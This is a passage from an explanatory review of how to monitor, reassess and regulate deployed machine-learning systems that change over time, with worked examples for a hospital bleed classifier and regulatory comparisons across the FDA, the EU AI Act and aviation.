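Some cases never get a label, and they are rarely a random selection. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show a bleed and the classifier finds 80 of them. If radiologists recheck only the scans it flags, they will find its false alarms but none of the 20 missed bleeds. Rechecking a random tenth of the scans it clears would find about two of these. Multiplying the number found by ten gives an unbiased but rough estimate of how many bleeds the classifier missed.

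Labels are hardest to use when the system itself has altered them. TREWS, an early-warning system for sepsis, makes high-risk patients more likely to receive antibiotics, which has reduced deaths in hospital. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* uses this example to show how a successful prediction can change the outcome it predicted. Suppose the system correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk of dying without treatment, and treating them halves that risk. About 15 die instead of 30, so the system appears to overstate the risk by a factor of two. If its developers retrained it on these outcomes, it would predict a lower risk for similar patients and might stop raising the alerts that lead to their treatment.

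A simple response is to compare predictions with outcomes only for some patients, such as those who were not treated. Untreated patients are unrepresentative, however, because clinicians tend to treat the patients who look sickest. This bias can also change over time, because clinicians may respond to more alerts as they come to trust the system.

### Tracking an error rate with a bound

Even with good labels, a hospital that checks its results every week will eventually see a bad week by chance. As with repeated tests of updates, each recalculation of an ordinary confidence bound raises the chance that it will have been wrong at least once. Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated this by generating 1,000 sequences of data with a known average and recalculating an ordinary 90% bound after every new value. The bound had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of the sequences.

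Their method uses a bound that stays valid however often anyone looks. It sounds an alarm when

$$L_t > U + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}},$$

where $U$ is an upper bound on the error rate in the original test, $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase the user will tolerate, and $L_t$ is a lower bound on the average error rate over the first $t$ labelled demands in use. If that average never really exceeds the tolerated level, the chance of *ever* sounding an alarm is at most the sum of the error probabilities allowed for the two bounds.

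There are several ways to calculate $L_t$. Podkopaev and Ramdas mainly use one that requires numerical computation, but a simpler relative has a formula:

$$L_t = \hat R_t - \frac{1}{t}\left(\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda} + \frac{-\ln(1-\lambda)-\lambda}{\lambda}\,V_t\right).$$

Here $\hat R_t$ is the observed error rate, $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the bound is ever wrong, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user fixes in advance. $V_t$ is the sum of the squared differences between each demand's score (1 for an error, 0 otherwise) and the error rate observed before that demand. The bound holds however the true error rate drifts, provided that the results are independent and the labelled demands are a fair sample.

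Suppose the vendor tested the version now in use on 1,000 scans and found 20 errors. The upper bound on its error rate is then about 3.1% at 97.5% confidence, and a tolerance of 1.9 points puts the alarm limit at 5%. The hospital uses $\delta = 0.025$ and $\lambda = 0.3$, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. The classifier's true error rate on the hospital's scans is 10% from the first day. If the errors arrive at exactly that rate, the bound changes as follows.

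| Labelled scans | Errors | Observed error rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% | Below 0 |
| 200 | 20 | 10% | 2.2% |
| 300 | 30 | 10% | 4.2% |
| 400 | 40 | 10% | 5.2% |

The alarm sounds after about 370 scans, which takes more than seven weeks at 50 labelled scans a week. It would take about 100 scans if the true error rate were 20%, and about 1,600 if it were 7%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proves a similar pattern for a related method, whose expected delay is shorter when the change is more harmful.

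The delay is much longer if the classifier starts well. Suppose it errs on 2% of the first 1,000 scans and on 10% after that. Its average error rate since the first day does not pass 5% until 600 scans after the change. The alarm comes about 1,400 scans after the change, when the classifier has made some 140 further errors. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe one remedy, which is to start a new test at every scan and respond to the first alarm from any of them. This limits how often false alarms occur, but no longer limits the chance of ever having one. If the 5% limit is taken as fixed and the tests are set to average at least 10,000 scans before a false alarm, the delay would be about 930 scans.

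*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether the error rate exceeds the limit at any moment, using an imaginary gambler who bets that it does. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money. With a limit of 5% and a fixed stake, each error might multiply the money by 1.95 and each correct answer by 0.95. While the error rate is within the limit, the gambler cannot expect to gain, so the chance of ever reaching 40 units is at most 1 in 40, however often the total is checked. If the classifier errs on 10% of scans from the start, the gambler typically reaches 40 units after about 180 scans.

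A gambler who kept betting that the error rate was above the limit would lose nearly all their money during a long good period, which would delay a later alarm. Timans and colleagues therefore bet nothing while the observed error rate is below the limit. They can calculate that rate from recent results only.

### Monitoring with few labels

The software library MAPIE now includes Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, with a warning that it needs at least some labelled data. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces that need by using a second model to produce provisional labels. Suppose these labels differ from the hospital classifier's output on 8% of unlabelled scans. On a small set of scans with true labels, they differ on 5%, while the classifier is wrong on 6%. The provisional labels understate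 the error rate by about 1 point, so the corrected estimate is 8 + 6 − 5 = 9%. This correction makes the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor, although a poor model can make the estimate less precise.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on an image classifier given gradually noisier pictures and on a language model given harder questions. At each step the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled examples. The table gives the approximate step at which each event occurred.

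| Test | Average error rate passes the limit | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with provisional labels added | Alarm with no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy pictures | 600 | 800 | 760 | None |
| Harder questions | 280 | 530 | 500 | – |

The provisional labels shortened the delay by 20% in the first test and 12% in the second. The delay fell further when the second model was stronger. On the questions, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five models and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1.

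In runs without a harmful change, the false alarm rate stayed below its 15% target throughout. But the main tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which a hospital might find too high, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

Missed alarms are harder to count, because the number depends on how long the monitor runs. A small violation may never set off the alarm. With the formula above and $\lambda = 0.3$, the lower bound for a steady error rate of 6% settles at about 4.9%, just under the hospital's limit, although a smaller $\lambda$ would eventually bring it above the limit. A large violation that lasts will set off the alarm, but perhaps too late to be useful. In the hospital example with a 10% error rate from the first day, the chance that no alarm has sounded is up to one in four after 500 scans and up to about one in eight after 600.

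Timans and colleagues ran 50 trials each on detecting unfamiliar images, classifying satellite photographs taken over several years, and monitoring wear in naval gas turbines. On the first two tasks, an alarm based on the plain running average followed the true error rate closely but gave false alarms too often. The methods with a statistical guarantee kept false alarms within the limit but took longer to respond.

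*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) extends this kind of monitoring to credit scoring, and *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) extends it to settings with a fixed budget for buying labels.

### Systems that retrain themselves

If a system learns in use, monitoring can also determine when it should retrain and whether to keep the retrained version. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt at this for the US Navy, which wanted software to track activity on aircraft carrier decks.

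One design uses several image classifiers and a manager that weighs their answers. Each classifier has a reserved set of weights and an active set that keeps learning. The active weights can replace the reserved ones only if they meet the safety and performance standards. The reserved weights must also either fail those standards or, if the operator has chosen to maximise performance, perform worse than the active ones. The operator can also require human approval. A separate monitor retests the system on old tasks to check that it has not forgotten them, and can warn users, start retraining or shut the system down.

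The system's true accuracy is unknown while it is in use, so the monitor relies on trust scores, such as the classifier's confidence and how closely an image resembles the training data. Goodman and colleagues tested the design on handwritten digits that gradually rotated. A classifier trained on digits turned by up to 10 degrees got every digit right at 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% at 90 to 120. Retraining made no significant difference when the digits rotated quickly, but when they rotated more slowly, it kept accuracy higher and extended the range of angles the system could handle.

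Each retraining result is an average of only three runs, the task was very simple, and the experiments did not test the parts of the design meant to predict and certify future performance. The trust scores tended to fall when accuracy fell, but a model that has learned something wrong can give wrong answers with high confidence.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, put such scores on a firmer statistical basis. They monitor models that update themselves on unlabelled data, using each model's uncertainty as a sign of error. Their alarm stayed silent on ordinary photographs and on satellite images where the error rate rose but remained acceptable. The alarm sounded within 25 steps under severe image noise for every updating method they tried. They also made a model learn too fast, until it gave every picture the same label, and the alarm sounded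 soon afterwards.

The guarantee against false alarms depends on an assumption, roughly that misleading signs of error do not become much more common in use than they were in testing. Checking this assumption requires labels, but the method was meant to work without them. Uncertainty also failed as a signal for models that update only their last layer, so Schirmer and colleagues had to use another measure. Their label-free method was the one that gave no alarm in Zhang and colleagues' test. This may be partly because the model in that test did not update itself, since Schirmer and colleagues had found their way of setting thresholds less suitable for fixed models.

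### Records kept for compliance

The records that regulators require are often another source of evidence for operators. In September 2026, Lin and colleagues warned against treating such records as evaluations.

California's disengagement reports left out testing on private roads, in simulation and in other states, and each company chose its own routes. The state describes the reports as records of individual companies' activity, not as comparisons between companies. Federal crash reports can be unverified or duplicated, and they do not include the miles driven. Without the mileage, crash counts can mislead. For example, a company with 12 crashes in 3 million miles has three times as many crashes as one with 4 in 200,000 miles, but only a fifth of the crash rate.

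Lin and colleagues discuss a study that compared Waymo's crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with a benchmark for human drivers. This comparison is stronger evidence than a raw count, but however many miles it covers, it is fair only if the roads and conditions match. It also relies on data from Waymo, and the company being judged often has both the best records and an interest in the result.

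Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" that specifies the capability being assessed, the outcome measured, the amount of exposure, the conditions of use, how the data arose and what the comparison is. For a system that changes, the contract should also specify the version. A hospital's own incident reports need the same care, because if reports about the classifier fall by half, it may be making fewer mistakes, or doctors may be reporting fewer of them.

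### Limiting harm before the alarm

All these alarms sound only after failures have affected patients or passengers, which is a serious weakness. The usual response is to expose few people to a new version until it has a track record, and to be ready to withdraw it.

Suppose a vendor supplies a system to 100 hospitals that each use it to read 1,000 scans a month. The vendor can label 400 scans a month, and each label takes a month to arrive. If a new version errs on 10% of scans, the alarm goes off after about 370 labels, about two months after release. If every hospital has the new version, it will have made about 20,000 errors by then. If only one hospital has it and supplies all the labelled scans, the alarm also comes after about two months, but the new version will have made only about 200 errors. The evidence then covers only that hospital's patients, so the vendor still needs to add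 other hospitals in stages.

After an alarm, the vendor can roll back to the previous version if it has kept that version along with its settings and stored data. Rollback does not undo a missed bleed, and it helps little if new scanners caused the errors, because the old version would read the same scans. In that case, the hospital may have to return the work to its doctors.

### Enlarging a fleet on its own record

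When even one accident matters, operators need to know how fast they can expand a system's use. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how much more a fleet of self-driving vehicles can operate before the chance of an accident exceeds a chosen limit. They do not try to show that a vehicle will be safe for its whole life.

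The assessor states a probability $P$ that the vehicle has no fault that could cause an accident. Suppose the fleet has driven for some time without one and will now drive $k$ times as much again. Let $a$ be the chance that a faulty vehicle type would have come through the past operation without an accident. The lowest confidence in an accident-free future is

$$\min_{0\le a\le 1}\ \frac{P+(1-P)\,a^{1+k}}{P+(1-P)\,a}.$$

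The worst case is a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but likely to cause an accident in future. With $P = 0.9$ and five times as much driving ahead, this gives $a \approx 0.69$ and a confidence of 94%.

One of the paper's schedules is for test cars on public roads. The maker wants at least 90% confidence that no accident will happen, and starts with $P = 0.8$. Under this schedule, the fleet can drive three times as much as it already has.

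| Month | Cars | Accident-free car-months by the end | Further car-months allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the fleet then stays at nine cars, the 39 car-months last 4.3 months. Nobody can credibly claim that such a car has no dangerous faults, so Bishop and colleagues use 80% confidence that its accident rate is at most 1 per 100 million kilometres. At 10,000 kilometres per car per month, that rate adds a risk of about 1% over the first 100 car-months, which they treat as negligible.

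The schedule does not justify the first month, when the car has no record and the method guarantees only the initial 80%. One accident would destroy the confidence. Bishop and colleagues consider that reasonable for early operation, because an acceptably safe car should almost never have an accident so soon. Somebody still has to decide whether a 10% chance of an accident is acceptable.

The method works better for vehicles with simple tasks in closed surroundings, such as a factory or a mine. In another example, five such vehicles run for 24 months, giving 120 vehicle-months of experience. With $P = 0.92$, this supports 600 more vehicle-months at 95% confidence, enough for the same five vehicles to run for ten years. If the maker adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet will use up the 600 vehicle-months in about ten months. If the maker instead adds three a month for the first year and ten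 a month after that, the period covered never falls below 15.4 months.

These schedules assume that the vehicle stays the same. Suppose the maker of the test cars updates the cars' software at the end of month 3. The 13 car-months come from the old version, so the allowance of 39 drops to zero and, strictly, the maker should go back to one car. Bishop and colleagues would let the old record count if the maker convincingly showed that the update did not make the cars less safe, but they leave open how to combine the two calculations.

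A rough combination is possible if the maker is 95% confident that the update did no harm, whatever the old version's accident rate. The maker then subtracts the 5% doubt from the 10% limit, which leaves 5% for accidents that the old version might also have had. This cuts the allowance from 39 car-months to about 11, or just over a month for nine cars. A second update with the same doubt would use up the remaining 5% if it came before the new version had built up its own record.

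## When a change calls for a new assessment

The maker of the test cars lost its allowance of 39 car-months when it updated their software, although no car had crashed and nobody had found a fault. An assessment can lapse like this because it relies on facts about a system and its surroundings that can change.

An assessor needs a record of what an assessment relies on, and can then compare each change to the system with that record. This avoids wasting evidence that is still relevant, as happens when every change ends the assessment. It also takes into account what has changed, which a fixed end date does not.

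### A small assurance case

An assurance case is such a record, consisting of a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) reports that engineers have used assurance cases successfully for new aviation applications while the regulations for those applications were still being developed.

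Suppose the hospital uses its classifier to sort the radiologists' queue. Radiologists still read every scan, but flagged scans go to the front. The hospital claims that at most 1 bleed in 100 waits more than an hour for a radiologist, and supports this with three sub-claims.

1. The classifier flags at least 95% of bleeds.
2. Radiologists read every flagged scan within an hour.
3. Radiologists read at least 80% of unflagged scans within an hour anyway.

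At most 5% of bleeds then go unflagged, and at most 20% of those wait more than an hour, so the share of bleeds that wait too long is at most 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%. This calculation also assumes that the bleeds the classifier misses wait no longer than other unflagged scans.

When the vendor retrains the model and changes nothing else, some of this argument stands and some needs checking.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | Assumption | After the retraining |
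|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier flags at least 95% of bleeds | The old model found 966 of 1,000 bleeds in a test | The test scans resemble the hospital's | Test the new model |
| Radiologists read every flagged scan within an hour | Six months of reading times | The number of flags stays about the same | Keep the records, but count the new model's flags |
| Radiologists read 80% of unflagged scans within an hour | The same records | Radiologists have as much time for unflagged scans as before | Keep the records, but count the new model's flags |
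| Missed bleeds wait no longer than other unflagged scans | Waiting times for bleeds that the old model missed | The classifier goes on missing the same kinds of bleed | Check again |
| The test labels show which scans contain a bleed | Two radiologists labelled each scan | The hospital still uses the same guideline | Stands |

A hospital that only retested the model would skip the fourth row, which could be a serious mistake. Suppose the new model also flags 95% of bleeds, but all the ones it misses are on night-time scans, 60% of which wait more than an hour. The three numbered sub-claims can all still be true, yet 0.05 × 0.60 = 3% of bleeds now wait too long. Terrosi and colleagues' simulated cars became less safe for a similar reason. The retrained controller made mistakes that its monitor was worse at catching.

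Other changes affect other rows. If the hospital replaces the software that sorts the queue, the test of the classifier is still valid, but the hospital has to time the flagged scans again. A new guideline on what counts as a bleed affects the last row.

An assurance case can guide these checks only if its writers recorded the relevant assumptions and someone tells the hospital about the change. Assurance cases also tend to be static. Asaadi and colleagues observe that engineers usually write the argument before deployment, and that a component that later learns or adapts can invalidate an accepted case.

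### Recalculating confidence during use

Asaadi and colleagues want part of the assurance case to be a number that a computer can update while the system runs. This number, which they call an assurance measure, is the probability that the system currently has the property claimed for it. Earlier attempts to quantify confidence in an assurance case had mostly examined the structure of the argument and relied on subjective judgements.

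Their example is a pilotless aircraft steering along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the nose wheel is from the centre line and how far the aircraft's heading is off. A conventional controller uses these two estimates to steer. One claim in the assurance case is that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centre line.

The true distance from the line, $y_t$ at time $t$, is unknown during the taxi. Asaadi and colleagues divide the width of the runway into nine intervals, seven of which lie within the 2-metre limit, and calculate

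$$\Pr(|y_t| < 2\text{ m}) = \sum_{k=1}^{7} \Pr(y_t \in I_k \mid \text{observations so far}),$$

where $I_1$ to $I_7$ are those seven intervals. At each step, the calculation uses the aircraft's probable position a moment earlier and the estimates that the controller acted on to predict where the aircraft is now. It then adjusts the prediction using the current image. If a separate check finds that the image is unlike those in the training data, the image counts for less. Running the calculation forward without new images gives a forecast. An operator could set a minimum for the measure and have the aircraft slow down or stop if the value falls below it.

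Software can recalculate a probability many times while an aircraft taxis, but the written argument is meant to convince people, so Asaadi and colleagues think it makes more sense to revise it between missions. They left using the measure in those revisions to future work.

The measure can also be high when the model gives no information about the aircraft's position. The model spreads its probability evenly when the observations are unlike the data used to build it, which Asaadi and colleagues consider an advantage. But if each of the nine intervals gets an equal share, the measure is 7/9, or 78%. An operator who set the minimum at 75% would get no alarm in that case.

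### Guarding a component that nobody understands

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that testing is not enough and that to rely on a critical system, people have to know how it works, how it fails and why it has the properties that matter. Engineers can find this out for traditional software, but nobody can yet for a large learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore treat the learned component as an untrusted black box and surround it with parts that check its output while it runs.

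They also favour assurance cases, but disagree with Asaadi and colleagues about where the confidence should come from. If the argument relies on the guard, the maker can retrain the model without reopening most of the argument. In the hospital's case, the strongest guard would be a guarantee that radiologists read *every* scan within an hour. The claim about waiting times would then hold however many bleeds the classifier missed. It would also hold without the classifier, so a guard this strong can make the model unnecessary. A weaker guard leaves more for the model to contribute, but the argument then depends more on how the model behaves.

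Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same reasoning to products that consist mostly of a language model. Developers train such a model to suppress harmful and useless output, but a huge number of individually rare defects remain, and neither further training nor better prompts will remove them all. Conventional programs have rare defects too, but engineers can't read a model's weights the way they can read a program. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that nobody can assure such a product without some form of external checking. Traditional software can check some AI-generated solutions. For other tasks, an operator can run several copies of the model on slightly different inputs and compare the answers.

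Neither paper responds to the other, but each provides grounds for an objection to the other. Bloomfield and Rushby could object that the assurance measure is another form of testing. Its probabilities come from runs in a flight simulator, and it relates images to the aircraft's position using another learned model, an ensemble of 280 decision trees trained on images from the same simulated environments as the network. The measure can show that the network's estimates were good in conditions like those, but not why they were good or what would happen in conditions that nobody simulated. Retraining the network also changes how its estimates relate to the true position, so somebody has to fit the probabilities again before the measure applies to the new version.

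Asaadi and colleagues would object that a guard does not keep an assessment current, because retraining can change the failures the guard has to catch. Bloomfield and Rushby also accept that a guard may have to use AI, because it is difficult to recognise pedestrians or road signs without it. Such a guard is another black box, and its maker may retrain it as well. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for AI guards that are built differently from the systems they check and are demonstrably more reliable. Somebody would have to collect operating data to show that a guard is more reliable, and to show it again after each update.

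Relying on a guard is the better approach where engineers can build a simple one, such as a brake that responds to measured distance. It gives grounds for confidence on the first day, before there are any operating data. As data accumulate, an assessor can use them to check whether the guard and the component still work well together. The approach is least useful for general-purpose AI agents. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that correctness is hard to specify and check for such systems, and that some of the harm may come from what an agent can do when it works properly.

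### The FDA's change plans

A regulator has to decide whether a vendor may release an update, even when engineers disagree about the best evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged, so significant changes generally require a new submission. In 2019 the agency proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission.

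The FDA's current recommendations are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). They are not binding, and plans are optional. A plan has three parts, which the FDA's 2024 version explains in detail.

1. **The description of modifications** lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining on new scans or supporting more makes of scanner. The FDA recommends keeping the list short and including only changes that the manufacturer can test.
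2. **The modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. It includes the criteria that an update must meet.
3. **The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, considers how the changes affect one another, and describes their cumulative effect.

The protocol deals with several problems from the earlier section on long series of updates. The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one. This combines the Baseline and Reset policies and gives some protection against the weakness of each. Manufacturers who plan to reuse test data should explain how they will keep developers from learning too much about the data. If an update fails its criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it must record the failure and leave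 the update out. The manufacturer may test again if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. That exception is sensible, but it could let a bad update through on a second attempt.

The FDA allows plans for devices that update themselves. In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff confirmed that the recommendations apply to continuously learning devices. A plan has to state whether updates are automatic and whether every copy of the device will get the same update, since copies could instead adapt separately to each hospital. The FDA acknowledges that automatic updates are more complex, and suggests that manufacturers limit how much these updates can change the device. It doesn't specify the limits, and encourages manufacturers to discuss them with its reviewers before applying.

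Several kinds of change still call for a new submission. The FDA illustrates them with invented devices.

| Device | Change | New submission? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses skin lesions | It runs on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the planned specifications | No | The plan covers the change, and the tests met its criteria |
| The same software | It uses images from a thermographic camera | Yes | The plan does not mention this type of camera |
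| The same software | Patients use it themselves instead of their doctors | Yes | The plan does not address the new risks |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | The manufacturer retrains it as planned, but judges the results by a different reference standard | Yes | The manufacturer did not follow the protocol |
| Software that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining also lets it predict instability in advance, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this | Yes | The plan has no methods for testing predictions |

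The last example shows that an improvement can also call for a new assessment. The retrained software performed its original task as well as before, but nobody had agreed on how to test the new task. Changes to the plan itself generally need a new submission too. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks legal action, including seizure of the device.

The FDA also limits how far a chain of products can move away from what it has reviewed. Most AI devices reach the US market because they are "substantially equivalent" to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, a competitor must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, as it was before any planned changes. A modified version can be used for this comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

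*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found a plan for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and suspect barriers that nobody has yet identified. Many vendors may also not intend to retrain their devices at all, which would fit what Brecker and colleagues heard from organisations that keep their systems locked.

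Use of predetermined change control plans is growing in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counts 34 radiology AI devices with such plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared by the FDA in 2025. But none of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or specified how much drift would lead the manufacturer to retrain, so a hospital could not learn from a summary what would prompt a change to its classifier.

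### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk AI system goes on the market, and a new one after any "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose.

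Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in use, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A vendor that retrains a classifier itself can instead rely on the definition of substantial modification, which already excludes planned changes. Like the FDA's approach, Article 43(4) lets the provider describe future changes early and then make them without a new assessment.

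*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not say how detailed a provider's description of future changes must be, and that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the EU's separate law on medical devices. A provider may therefore have to judge the same update by two standards. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the subject in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

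These duties do not yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 43 is in section 5, but it concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in section 1, which is delayed. As of December 2026, the Act therefore does not require anyone to repeat a conformity assessment because of an update.

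High-risk systems already on the market are exempt from the new rules unless their design changes significantly. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* notes that the cut-off for this exemption is still 2 August 2026, because the amending law moved the other dates but not this one. A vendor whose classifier was on sale by then could keep it outside the Act for years by leaving it unchanged, but could lose the exemption by retraining it substantially. The vendor therefore has a reason to keep an old model in service even as the hospital's patients and scanners change.

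### Learning in flight

Aviation regulators have been stricter about systems that learn in operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that finish learning before approval and stay frozen afterwards. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Neither document gives manufacturers a route to approval for an aircraft system that learns in flight. The taxiing aircraft used "learned" AI, since engineers had trained its network in advance.

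A manufacturer can still retrain a model on the ground and seek approval for the new version. Aviation rules classify a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on reliability or other characteristics that matter for airworthiness, and as major otherwise. The classification therefore depends on the change's effect, not on how many lines of code or weights the engineers altered. Someone has to measure that effect, which for a neural network usually means testing it again.

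### Triggers for disclosure

All these rules assume that somebody outside the company can find out about a change. Abraham and Bucknall, whose scorecard showed how little many providers disclose about their changes, propose three triggers that would oblige a provider to announce a change. A capability trigger concerns what a system can do, a behavioural drift trigger how it acts, and a component trigger its parts, such as its model or safety filters.

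Disclosing a change takes less work than a new assessment, so the threshold for disclosure can be lower. A provider could reasonably announce a hundred small changes a year, but could hardly arrange a hundred conformity assessments. Each trigger also catches changes that the others miss. A provider might replace a filter without visibly changing its usual test results, in which case only a component trigger would apply. A drift trigger could catch the combined effect of many small adjustments that each seem too minor to announce.

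### One retrained classifier under each rule

The rules differ most when an update is good on average but bad for some people. Suppose the vendor tests the hospital's old and retrained classifiers on the same 1,000 bleeds.

| Patients with a bleed | Found by the old model | Found by the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 800 aged under 80 | 776 (97%) | 792 (99%) |
| 200 aged 80 or over | 190 (95%) | 184 (92%) |
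| All 1,000 | 966 (96.6%) | 976 (97.6%) |

The claim in the hospital's assurance case that at most 1% of bleeds wait too long still holds for patients as a whole. The retrained model misses 2.4% of all bleeds, and 20% of those missed wait more than an hour, which comes to about 0.5%. For patients aged 80 or over, the model misses 8% of bleeds, so the same calculation gives 1.6%, which is above the limit. Whether the case has lapsed depends on whether the hospital made its claim about all patients together or about each age group.

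Under the FDA's system, the outcome depends on the vendor's plan. Suppose the plan covers retraining and allows sensitivity to fall by at most 5 percentage points in any age group, which the vendor must show with 95% confidence. Among the older patients, the retrained model missed 8 bleeds that the old one had found, and found 2 that the old one had missed. The estimated loss is 3 points, but with only 200 older patients it could plausibly be as large as 5.6 points, so the update fails and the vendor may not release it. The update would have passed with the same rates in about 340 older patients. If the plan had set a criterion only for overall sensitivity, the vendor could have released the update at once, without another FDA review.

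The FDA tells manufacturers to consider subgroups, among other topics, but the manufacturer proposes the criteria and the reviewers decide whether they are strict enough. At least one plan included a subgroup check. The developers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, updated it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the update had to meet the original targets for overall sensitivity and specificity, and that the developers also compared its performance in subgroups with the previous version's before releasing it.

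Most vendors have no plan. A vendor without one must itself judge whether the retraining could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and must apply to the FDA if it could. The gain for younger patients also counts as an effect, so the higher average does not exempt the vendor from making this judgment.

In the EU, the vendor would not need a new conformity assessment under the AI Act today. From August 2028, whether it needed one would depend first on the original documentation. If the documentation described regular retraining and limits on how performance might change, and the new model was within those limits, the update would not be a substantial modification. If the documentation did not mention retraining, it would depend on whether a loss of 3 points in one age group affects compliance with requirements such as an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act sets no figure, so two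 competent assessors could reach different conclusions.

The nearest equivalent in aviation would be a runway camera system that has become better overall but worse under cloud. If it had changed by learning during flights, the European guidance would not cover it. If engineers had retrained it on the ground, they could treat the change as minor only after showing that the loss under cloud did not appreciably affect reliability, regardless of any improvement in clear weather.

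The disclosure trigger for components would clearly apply, because the vendor has replaced the model. The capability trigger probably would not, since the classifier still does the same job. Whether the drift trigger applies would depend on how the vendor measures behaviour. The two models disagree on 5% of the bleeds in older patients. If they disagree on 2.5% of the other bleeds, the overall disagreement rate is 3%, so a threshold of 4% would miss the change unless the vendor applied it to each age group.

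After an announcement, the hospital still would not know whether the new model is acceptable, but it could ask for the results by age. Until the results arrived, it could have radiologists read the scans of its oldest patients first, whatever the classifier's answer.
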